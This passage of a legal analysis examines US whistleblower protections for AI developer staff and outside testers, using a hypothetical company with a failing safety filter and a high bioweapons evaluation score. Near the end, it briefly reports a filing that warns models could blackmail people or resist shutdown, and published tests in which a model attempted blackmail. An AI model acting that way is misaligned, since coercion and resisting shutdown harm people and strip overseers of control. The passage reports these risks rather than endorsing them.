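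The NRC considered letting companies close some channels for reporting safety concerns if others stayed open. It decided against this partly because of a July 1989 ruling by the Secretary of Labor on a worker's settlement with Gibbs & Hill. The settlement expressly let the worker take every safety concern to the NRC and barred him only from volunteering as a witness in NRC proceedings, but the Secretary still found the restriction unenforceable. The NRC concluded that it could not write guidance separating acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones, so it banned them all.

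Some companies objected that the rule would override agreements protecting proprietary information. The NRC replied that it already had regulations for keeping such information confidential. It said employers should at most require employees to tell the agency that material may be proprietary. This approach would work well for Fernhill's memo, because the engineer would mark it as possibly proprietary and the agency would then be responsible for keeping it from competitors. But the rule restricts contracts and does not expressly grant immunity from a trade secret claim.

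The rule has two other limits that matter for AI. It protects only communication with the NRC, which rejected a proposal to cover communication with anyone else, and it applies only to employment agreements. Commissioner James Curtiss supported the rule reluctantly and argued that the second limit was illogical, because a settlement that silences someone who was never an employee also deprives the agency of information. An AI developer's outside testers have often never been its employees.

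The NRC can enforce the ban by fining a company or by suspending or revoking its licence. It holds licensees responsible for their contractors' violations, and in 2007 it amended its rules to clarify that it can also fine unlicensed contractors and subcontractors (NRC, 2007). In May 2024 it cited Holtec International, the owner of the closed Indian Point plant in New York, over severance agreements that at least seven workers had signed. Zambito (2024), in *Feds*, reports that the terms discouraged workers from testifying against Holtec and required them to tell the company if a government agency contacted them. The NRC did not need evidence that the agreements had silenced anyone, and investigators found none. Holtec said it had corrected the wording for future agreements.

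Thirty-four years after the ban, the NRC thought Holtec might be using similar wording at its other sites. A ban like this works only if the regulator sees the contracts and the company fears the penalty. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor. Fernhill needs no federal licence to train or sell a model, though it has to accept the government's terms if it wants the government as a customer.

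### Reports of waste, fraud or abuse

One of those terms is clause 52.203-19 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The clause, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), forbids contractors from making employees or subcontractors sign or obey confidentiality agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse. Contractors must tell their current staff that any such restriction in an older agreement no longer has effect, and must put the same clause in their subcontracts. The government cannot spend appropriated funds on a contract if it finds that the contractor is not complying.

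The ban applies to contracts of any size, including purchases of off-the-shelf commercial products, according to a law firm's note on LexBlog. A company that sells standard chatbot subscriptions to an agency therefore has to comply, as does one that builds a custom system.

The clause lets people report much less than the nuclear rule does. It covers waste, fraud or abuse related to the performance of a government contract, but not danger alone. The report must go to an investigative or law enforcement official whom the agency has authorised to receive it, such as its inspector general. If Fernhill sold its model to an agency and falsely assured it that the filter worked, an engineer could report the memo as evidence of fraud. The clause would probably not help her if Fernhill had promised nothing about the filter, however dangerous the fault.

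### Protection against reprisals

Two statutes protect the contractor's staff. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers federal contracts and grants in general. Congress enacted it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016. Section 4701 of title 10 provides similar protection under Department of Defense and NASA contracts and grants. Both cover employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors.

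Section 4712 forbids an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of any of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of law related to a contract or grant
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

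She may take the evidence to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a federal employee who oversees the contract, the Department of Justice or another law enforcement agency, a court, a grand jury, or a manager or colleague whose job is to investigate misconduct. The federal centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements is not on this list, so a report to its staff would qualify only if the recipient also held one of the listed roles. California's Attorney General might count as a law enforcement agency, but the state's Office of Emergency Services probably would not.

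The danger an employee reports need not relate to the contract, at least as Congress worded these laws. In section 4712, the phrase "related to a Federal contract" comes directly after the words about violations of law. If it applied to the whole list, Congress would have had no reason to mention contracts separately under mismanagement and abuse of authority. Section 4701 is clearer still. PolicyRisk's *Contractor Employees*, which reproduces the statute, shows danger in a separate paragraph that does not mention contracts. The required connection is through the employer, which must have a federal contract or grant or be a subcontractor or subgrantee of a company that does. Fernhill could argue that Congress meant a law about contractors to cover only dangers arising from their government work, but the text does not state that limit.

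An employee who faces retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate her and pay her losses and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has not issued an order within 210 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Both statutes contain an anti-waiver clause, under which no "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can take these rights away. Fernhill could not use her NDA to defend dismissing her. The clause protects her less if Fernhill leaves her job alone but sues her for disclosing a trade secret. Neither statute grants immunity from such a claim, and their wording, like that of California's section 1107.1, does not settle whether the lawsuit would itself be retaliation.

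Both laws exclude the intelligence agencies and many disclosures by their contractors' staff. An engineer who found a fault while adapting a model for the National Security Agency would therefore lack this protection. Section 4712 also does not give anyone a new right to disclose classified information.

### AI developers and "other transactions"

In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for the whole government, added models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main purchasing schedule. Awards expire and agencies sometimes cancel them, so an employee who wants to rely on these laws needs to know which awards her company currently holds.

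She also needs to know what kind of agreement it is. Anthropic described its Pentagon award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, and the department's notice of OpenAI's award used the same term. The *Contracting Cone*, from the Pentagon's training university, DAU, defines other transactions as legally binding instruments "other than standard procurement contracts, grants, or cooperative agreements". They let the government negotiate terms with companies that avoid ordinary federal contracting, and the department can use them for research, prototypes and later production.

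That flexibility probably removes the protection. Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency" and a grantee as a person awarded a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* states that an other transaction is neither. Other transactions date from 1958, and Congress has amended section 4701 repeatedly without adding their holders, though it added grantees by name in 2014. An employee could still argue that any binding agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, because the statute's definition does not use the word "procurement". The FAR clause does not apply automatically either, because it belongs to the rules for procurement contracts. Nor does a separate ban on silencing agreements that Congress passed for Pentagon contracts in 2021, which appears in DFARS's *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*.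 The Pentagon could close the gap without new legislation by writing equivalent terms into each agreement.

A developer with an "other transaction" agreement at the Pentagon may also have an ordinary contract elsewhere in the government. If section 4712 protects disclosures about dangers to public health or safety even when they are unrelated to the contract, selling one small subscription to a civilian agency could extend that protection to all the developer's employees. When an agency buys through a reseller, the developer may be a subcontractor, and the section also covers subcontractors' employees.

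### Fernhill's memo and evaluation result

Suppose Fernhill's salaried safety tester sends the memo and the bioweapons score to an inspector general. Her protection depends on Fernhill's federal business:

| Fernhill's federal business | Memo | Bioweapons score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract for the new model, with a false assurance that the filter works | FAR clause and section 4712 apply | Section 4712 probably applies |
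| Ordinary contract for an older model only | Section 4712 probably applies | Section 4712 may apply |
| Other transaction agreement only | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| None | No protection | No protection |

The tester can disclose the memo most safely when the government has bought the model. The false assurance may be fraud, so she can suspect a violation of law, and the federal trade secret immunity then also covers her. If she sent the memo to a member of Congress instead, section 4712 would still protect her job, but the FAR clause would not apply, because a legislator is not an authorised investigator.

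When the government has bought only an older model, she has to rely on the danger ground, and Fernhill will dispute that the danger is "specific". The score shows only what the model can do in a test, so the company can reply that its safeguards stop users from getting it to do the same. The memo weakens that reply by showing how the filter fails, so her case is stronger with both documents. Even then, if she suspects no violation of law, Fernhill could bring a trade secret claim, and she would have only the uncertain common-law privilege to rely on.

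Federal contracting law might protect the contractor whom Fernhill hired to attack the model's safeguards, and whom California's statute leaves out. Section 4712 covers her if she is employed by a testing firm that is Fernhill's subcontractor on the federal contract. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites the section as a precedent for protecting evaluators' staff in a pending federal bill. But it notes that many evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships with developers, and such a partnership may not make the testing firm a subcontractor.

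## Securities rules on confidentiality agreements, 2002 to 2026

Securities law lets employees of AI developers report to a federal agency even if their employer has no government contracts. Parts of the law apply even to privately held companies. But it exists to protect investors, so an engineer can use it to report a safety finding only if the finding bears on something the company told investors.

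### Employees of listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Its whistleblower provision, section 1514A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, forbids a company to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise punish an employee for reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of SEC rules or of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct she reports falls into one of these categories. She can report it to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or internal investigator.

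The section covers companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, according to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. (OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, handles retaliation complaints for the Department of Labor.) These are mostly companies listed on a stock exchange. The original wording, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, did not mention subsidiaries, but Congress added them in 2010. This helps the staff of Google, which is a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet.

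In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bars a listed company's contractors from retaliating against their own employees for whistleblowing. A testing firm that works for a listed AI developer therefore probably cannot dismiss an employee for reporting the developer's fraud. The section does not clearly protect a self-employed tester, and it does not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm.

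An employee has 180 days to complain to OSHA. If the Department of Labor has not decided the case within 180 days of her complaint, she can sue in federal court for reinstatement, back pay and costs. She must show that her report contributed to the dismissal, but in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held that she need not prove a retaliatory motive. Most successful complaints to OSHA end in a settlement. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), across all the laws OSHA enforces, the agency found reasonable cause to believe that an employer had retaliated in 23 complaints in fiscal year 2023, while parties settled 868.

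The section's anti-waiver clause, which dates from 2010, also invalidates agreements to send these disputes to private arbitration, so a dismissed employee can take her case to open court even if her contract requires arbitration.

### Awards, and the need to report to the SEC

That clause was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created rewards for informants. The SEC pays a person between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects if original information she volunteers leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long. An engineer who goes to the press first can lose her award. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the denial of an award to a man who had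 told a journalist about suspected bribery but took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way (Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*).

Dodd-Frank has its own ban on retaliation, which applies to unlisted companies too. A dismissed whistleblower can go straight to court and claim double back pay. However, the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, had reported suspected violations only to senior managers when the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The SEC has since specified that whistleblowers must report to it in writing to be protected.

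Fernhill's safety tester could easily make the same mistake. If she took the memo to her manager first, as most companies ask their staff to do, and Fernhill dismissed her before she reported to the SEC, she would have no claim under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her for reporting internally only if Fernhill were listed and she reasonably believed the memo revealed a fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The safest course under both acts is to write to the SEC before telling anyone at work.

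She can do so anonymously through a lawyer, but the GAO notes that the SEC may still have to produce documents in court that identify her. A memo with only two authors would give her little anonymity anyway.

### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

Neither act expressly prohibits silencing agreements. The SEC did so itself in 2011 with Rule 21F-17, the anti-impeding rule. Most phrases in the rule's main sentence have consequences for AI developers.

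Rule 21F-17(a) begins with "No person", so it is not limited to employers or listed companies. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company in Nebraska, over its separation agreements. A 2024 complaint to the SEC invoked the rule against OpenAI, which was also private. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad". A company could argue that Congress told the SEC to pay awards and outlawed retaliation, but never authorised it to regulate contracts. The SEC relies on its general power to make rules for the whistleblower programme, and a federal trial court in New York accepted that argument in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*. Few other courts have considered the question because companies usually settle.

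The rule protects any "individual", and the SEC has applied it to agreements with investors as well as staff, as the law firm Paul Hastings warned its clients. The rule therefore also covers the contractor Fernhill hired to attack its safeguards, although California's SB 53 does not.

The words "any action to impede" cover more than contracts. Proskauer, another law firm, quotes a compliance manual that forbade employees, under threat of discipline, to contact any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. The SEC treated the manual as a violation. The rule exempts confidentiality agreements about certain information from the legal representation of a client, so Fernhill's lawyers have less freedom to report than its engineers.

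The rule covers only communication with the SEC's own staff. Fernhill could satisfy it with an NDA that allowed reports to the SEC and prohibited reports to Congress, California's Attorney General and everyone else, though such an NDA might break other laws. The individual may communicate "directly" with the staff, without going through the company. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) explains that a separate paragraph lets SEC staff reply to an employee who has contacted them without first asking the company's lawyers.

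Finally, the report must concern "a possible securities law violation". The employee does not have to prove one, but danger to the public is not enough. This requirement limits what she can report more than it limits the SEC's power over the contract, because an NDA that forbids all contact with outsiders also forbids securities tips. The SEC could fine Fernhill for such an NDA even if Fernhill had always been honest with its investors.

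### Violations that silence nobody

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering company that grew out of Brown & Root, which had employed Joseph Macktal at Comanche Peak. KBR had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting the agency, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. The whistleblower's lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, describe the case in *Rule 21F-17 Violations*.

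A contract can violate the rule even if it has not silenced any employee. If the rule required proof that a contract had silenced someone, it would be hardest to enforce against the contracts that do so most effectively, because employees frightened into silence do not tell the regulator.

In some cases, the SEC has stretched the meaning of "impede". Several employers made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* questions whether this can impede anyone, since the declaration concerns the past and leaves the employee free to complain the next day. In its case against Two Sigma, an investment firm, the SEC answered that the declaration could expose people who had already reported and cost them their severance pay, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Penalizes Investment Adviser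 Two Sigma for Impeding Whistleblowing*. That answer is convincing for employees who have already written to the SEC, because they must lie, reveal themselves or give up the money, but the objection has some force for those who have not.

Other agreements let employees report but made them give up any award. Foot Locker's agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but barred them from receiving money for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The SEC treats this as impeding whistleblowers because Congress created the awards to persuade people to take the risk of reporting.

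### The enforcement record

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports and five over retaliation, by the GAO's count. Eleven of the cases over impeding fell in fiscal year 2024, more than in any earlier year. The following cases show the range of terms and penalties:

| Date | Company | What the term did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | KBR | Required permission to discuss internal investigations | $130,000 |
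| September 2023 | Monolith Resources | Made departing staff give up awards | $225,000 |
| January 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first | $18 million |
| September 2024 | Seven listed companies | Made staff give up awards | More than $3 million in total |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma | Made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaint | $90 million, including penalties for other violations |
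| May 2026 | Foot Locker | Made departing staff give up awards | $148,000 |

The September 2024 cases concerned terms in employment, separation and similar agreements. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC has repeatedly used the rule against standard separation agreements. Such a case takes few resources to bring because the agreement is most of the evidence, and it prompts other companies' lawyers to check their own templates.

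Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in April 2025, and the agency brought its first case under the rule during his tenure thirteen months later, against Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees had signed the agreements, so the penalty was roughly $1,000 per employee. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) presents the case as evidence that the SEC's priorities have not changed. Two months earlier, the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) had concluded that the SEC was giving such cases less emphasis. The numbers support Debevoise's conclusion, though the Foot Locker case shows that the present SEC still considers the rule valid and worth enforcing.

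SEC enforcement has fallen overall. The agency brought 583 actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*, then 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) reports 67 in the first half of fiscal year 2026, against 201 standalone actions a year before, although the pace picked up later. The agency also has fewer staff, since about 18 percent of its employees left in a single fiscal year (GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes*, 2026).

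The SEC (2026) defends the decline as a return to its proper work. In April it accused its former leaders of using resources to "run up numbers" and said it would concentrate on fraud and harm to investors. That policy makes the SEC less likely to bring a case over contract wording alone, but not necessarily less likely to bring one against an AI developer that lied about safety. The SEC still pays whistleblowers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency awarded more than $50 million to one person who had exposed a company for misleading investors about the success of one of its units. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counted fourteen award orders in the last nine days of September.

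A developer that relies on the current lull in enforcement takes a risk, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty. Under a different chairman, the agency could penalize Fernhill for a contract the company uses today.

### How a safety finding becomes a securities matter

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers private share sales, so it applies to AI developers long before they go public. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its blood-testing technology.

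Secrecy alone usually does not violate Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the rule's ban on misleading statements over a pure omission, but only over an omission that makes the company's other statements misleading. If Fernhill told investors nothing about its filter, the memo would probably not reveal a violation. The same is probably true if Fernhill said only that it takes safety seriously, because courts treat such phrases as too vague to deceive anyone. If Fernhill told investors that the filter reliably blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, the memo would contradict a specific claim.

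A company's risk warnings can also mislead investors. In 2018, Google's legal and policy staff described in an internal memo a software bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network. Alphabet had earlier warned investors that such problems could occur. It did not disclose the bug, and it said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that investors could sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Fernhill warned in its prospectus that its safeguards "could" fail when its engineers had already recorded a failure, an employee could reasonably suspect the same kind of violation.

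The facts of the Two Sigma case were even closer to Fernhill's situation. Employees had found vulnerabilities in the firm's investment models that could reduce clients' returns, and the firm waited until August 2023 to address them (Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*). But as an investment adviser, Two Sigma owed its clients duties that AI developers do not owe theirs, so Fernhill would not violate securities law merely by failing to repair a known fault.

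The three test items therefore qualify to different degrees:

- **The memo** qualifies if Fernhill made a specific claim about the filter to investors. Fernhill could reply that engineers can repair a filter in days and that investors would not care. That reply is weaker if the fault could delay the release of its main product.
- **The evaluation result** qualifies if Fernhill told investors that the model was below its danger threshold, or that it had taken every precaution it promised for models above it and had not. A high score that contradicts nothing is only evidence of danger.
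- **The weights** do not contradict any statement that an SEC lawyer could read, and the tester could report the violation without them.

When the memo or the score qualifies, the employee suspects a violation of law, so the federal immunity from trade secret claims can also apply. The SEC could then punish Fernhill for deceiving investors, but it has no general power to make the company fix the filter.

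### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Several of the largest AI developers now have public shareholders. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI submitted preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)), but in October Primack expected Anthropic to list first (*Anthropic files for its IPO*, 2026).

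Section 1514A begins to protect a company's staff when the company's registration statement takes effect, which is also when its duty to file regular reports begins. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its registration statement, known as an S-1, and noted that the statement was not yet effective. Because filing alone does not trigger the protection, OpenAI's preliminary filing gave its employees no new rights. Those who report securities violations to the SEC are already covered by Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17.

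The listing gave Anthropic's staff added protection for reports to Congress, other federal agencies and their own managers, as long as they reasonably believe they are reporting fraud or a breach of SEC rules. It added no protection for reports to a state office, or for a safety team member who thinks that a model is dangerous but that the company has described the danger honestly.

A company that goes public also makes many more statements that a finding could contradict. Its prospectus must describe the material risks of the investment, and it must then report every quarter. Anthropic's S-1 warns that its models could blackmail people or resist being shut down, according to an article in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the document is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". But a disagreement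 about emphasis is not a securities violation, and Anthropic had already published tests in which a model attempted blackmail. An employee would need a finding that contradicts a particular sentence, or that shows that something the company described as only possible has already happened and the company did not tell investors.

The SEC might be particularly interested in such a finding because retail investors could lose money. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for them. In its results for fiscal year 2026, the SEC (2026) announced a new working group on fraud against retail investors.

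### Other federal agencies

If Fernhill deceived its customers about the filter but told investors nothing, an engineer would naturally turn to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The GAO found that the FTC has no authority to protect her from retaliation. The FTC considers contracts that impede its investigations unenforceable, but of the four agencies the GAO examined, only the SEC acts directly against restrictive NDAs. FTC officials told the GAO that some witnesses had refused to cooperate because of an NDA, and that others had spoken only after alerting the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. OSHA acts against an NDA only if the employer uses it to retaliate, though it will not close a retaliation complaint if the settlement restricts reports to the government.

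The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, adopted a rule in 2017 that closely follows the SEC's. It first enforced the rule in June 2024 against the commodity trader Trafigura, as part of a $55 million settlement that also covered other violations. The rule protects reports of possible violations of the Commodity Exchange Act, so it would rarely cover a memo about a model's safeguards.

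The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in July 2024 that broad NDAs could violate the whistleblower law for workers in consumer finance. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the law did not change. An engineer at a company that uses AI to decide on loans might be able to use the law. Fernhill's engineers probably could not, unless Fernhill provided a consumer financial service or a substantial service to a company that provides one.

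The National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer can break labor law just by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance interpreting the decision broadly, but this did not overturn the decision. The underlying law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and it excludes most supervisors. Two engineers who complain that Fernhill punishes people for writing candid memos might be protected, but a warning that the public is in danger has a much weaker connection to their working conditions.

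## The federal trade secret immunity of 2016 and its tests in court

An insider's main protection against a trade secret suit is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2016. It covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, but several judges have let companies' suits proceed until the employee could prove that it applied.

### How Congress came to adopt it

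By 2016 a growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaching NDAs. Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, described the tactic in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Judges had recognised a limited privilege to disclose secrets in the public interest, but its scope was unclear and most employees had never heard of it. Menell proposed a fixed exception for disclosures to people who already have a duty to keep secrets, such as federal officials, who face penalties for leaking them, and lawyers, who must protect their clients' confidences. If a secret goes only to such people, competitors don't learn it and it keeps its commercial value.

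Congress was then considering the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gave owners of trade secrets a federal right to sue. Congressional staff noticed an early draft of Menell's academic article, and section 7 of the act implements its proposals, according to Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley sponsored the amendment. President Obama signed the act on 11 May 2016, according to Whistleblower Network News' *“Defend Trade Secrets Act” Signed into Law* (2016). Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), written by an opponent of the act, called the provision "narrow, but potentially useful".

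The 2016 immunity replaced a weaker exception in federal trade secret law, which let people report a suspected violation to a government body only if that body had "lawful authority with respect to that violation". The old exception applied only to the federal law, so a company could still sue under state law. The new immunity covers both federal and state law and adds lawyers as permitted recipients.

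### What the text requires

The immunity, set out in full in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets*, protects "an individual", which includes employees, contractors, unpaid testers and a lawyer who passes a client's documents to an agency. It does not protect organisations, so if a testing firm sent Fernhill's memo to a regulator in its own name, the employee who sent it could claim the immunity but the firm could not.

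The immunity covers criminal and civil liability for the disclosure under both the federal act and state trade secret law. Companies usually sue under both, so immunity under only one would give little protection.

A whistleblower must make the disclosure "in confidence", a phrase the immunity provision does not define. A letter to a named official that asks for confidential treatment should qualify, but a comment on a public website would not. Copying a journalist on the letter would probably forfeit her immunity for disclosing to both the official and the journalist. The condition concerns how she makes the disclosure, so she should still be immune if an official later leaked the letter.

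The recipient can be any federal, state or local official. The section no longer requires the official to have authority over the suspected violation, so an engineer does not lose her immunity by choosing the wrong office. She could write to the SEC, California's Attorney General, the state's Office of Emergency Services or the federal centre that tests AI models. She can also disclose the secret "indirectly", for example through a lawyer, or disclose it only to "an attorney". Foreign officials are not on the list, so the section does not cover a report to the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute.

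To be immune, a person must disclose the trade secret "solely" to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The suspicion does not have to be correct, and it can concern any law, including one unrelated to fraud or safety. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because few people act from one motive. An engineer who wants to warn the government may also dislike her manager or hope for an SEC award.

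A separate provision covers secrets in a "complaint or other document" that a person files under seal, and so out of the public record, in a lawsuit or other proceeding. Another lets someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, if she files any document containing the secret under seal and otherwise discloses it only by court order.

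These provisions may help Fernhill's salaried safety tester, who worries about the model but suspects no violation of law. The immunity does not cover her original report. But if Fernhill dismisses her for it, the dismissal may violate California's section 1107.1, and she would then suspect a violation. She could give the memo to a lawyer to investigate the dismissal and file the memo under seal in her lawsuit. The provision on sealed documents does not require the secret to concern lawbreaking.

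### The notice in employment contracts

Menell also wanted NDAs to include notice of the exception. Since May 2016, employers have had to give employees, contractors and consultants notice of the immunity in every new or updated contract with them that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The contract can instead refer to a separate policy document that explains how to report suspected violations.

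An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but under the federal act it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee. Courts can award exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary damages when someone misappropriates a secret willfully and maliciously. If a disclosure cost Fernhill $1 million, the missing notice could save the engineer up to $2 million plus Fernhill's legal fees, but she might still owe the $1 million. The section does not mention the extra damages that state trade secret laws allow, so Fernhill could seek those instead.

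The penalty is weak because it matters only after a company has sued and won. An employee who kept quiet because they never learned of the immunity gives the company no reason to sue. The SEC, by contrast, can fine a company for the wording of its contracts alone.

### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity's largest gap is that it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. A report may still qualify if the developer made a false public statement or breached the safety duties that California and New York have recently imposed on developers. An engineer often won't know whether a law applies, but asking a lawyer is arguably part of "investigating" a suspected violation, so a lawyer is the safest first recipient.

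The immunity may not block a suit for breach of an NDA, which is a contract claim. Menell's proposal would have assured employees that consulting a lawyer about reporting illegal conduct did not breach their NDAs, but Congress mentioned only trade secret law. The engineer could argue that the immunity would be pointless if a company could sue over the same disclosure for breach of contract. Fernhill could answer that Congress knew how to override contracts, having done so in the Sarbanes-Oxley and contractor statutes, but did not do so here.

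Companies can also bring property claims such as conversion, the wrongful taking or keeping of someone else's property. In the first case under the section, the court found that the employer would probably succeed on such a claim, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020).

The immunity also leaves a person liable for unlawful access to material. The main law on such access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute that also allows private lawsuits. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For years courts disagreed about whether an employee violated it by misusing files she was allowed to open. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds her access if she enters files, folders or databases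 that are off limits to her, but not if she opens a file she is allowed to open for a bad reason.

An engineer who reads the memo in a folder open to her team therefore does not violate the federal act, whatever she does with it later. She might violate it if she used a colleague's password or logged in after Fernhill dismissed her. State computer laws vary and can be broader.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, private evaluators or the public. If the engineer asks an independent testing laboratory to check the memo before she reports it, the section does not protect that disclosure unless she is using the laboratory to pass the memo to an official. This limitation is serious for AI because many of the people best able to judge whether a safeguard fails work outside government.

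### The first rulings

The first ruling came seven months after the act took effect. Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurance company Unum since 1985 and was a director of disability benefits. In September 2016 the company's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of how it handled claims. Later that week he took boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries and that Loftus had secured them so that they would not be destroyed. Unum sued him for misappropriation and conversion.

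Loftus asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claims because of the immunity. The court refused in December 2016, saying that nobody yet knew which documents he had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) reads the decision as requiring a defendant to present evidence that the immunity applies. The court also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand all the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to any third party without permission.

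In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a federal court in California reached a similar result. An employee had threatened a sex discrimination claim and later sent complaints containing company information to a state agency. When she learned that her employer was investigating whether she had falsified her hours, she forwarded dozens of confidential documents to her personal email and photographed others. The court would not dismiss the trade secret claim because it could not tell what she had complained about or whether she had made her complaints in confidence. It also let a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim proceed.

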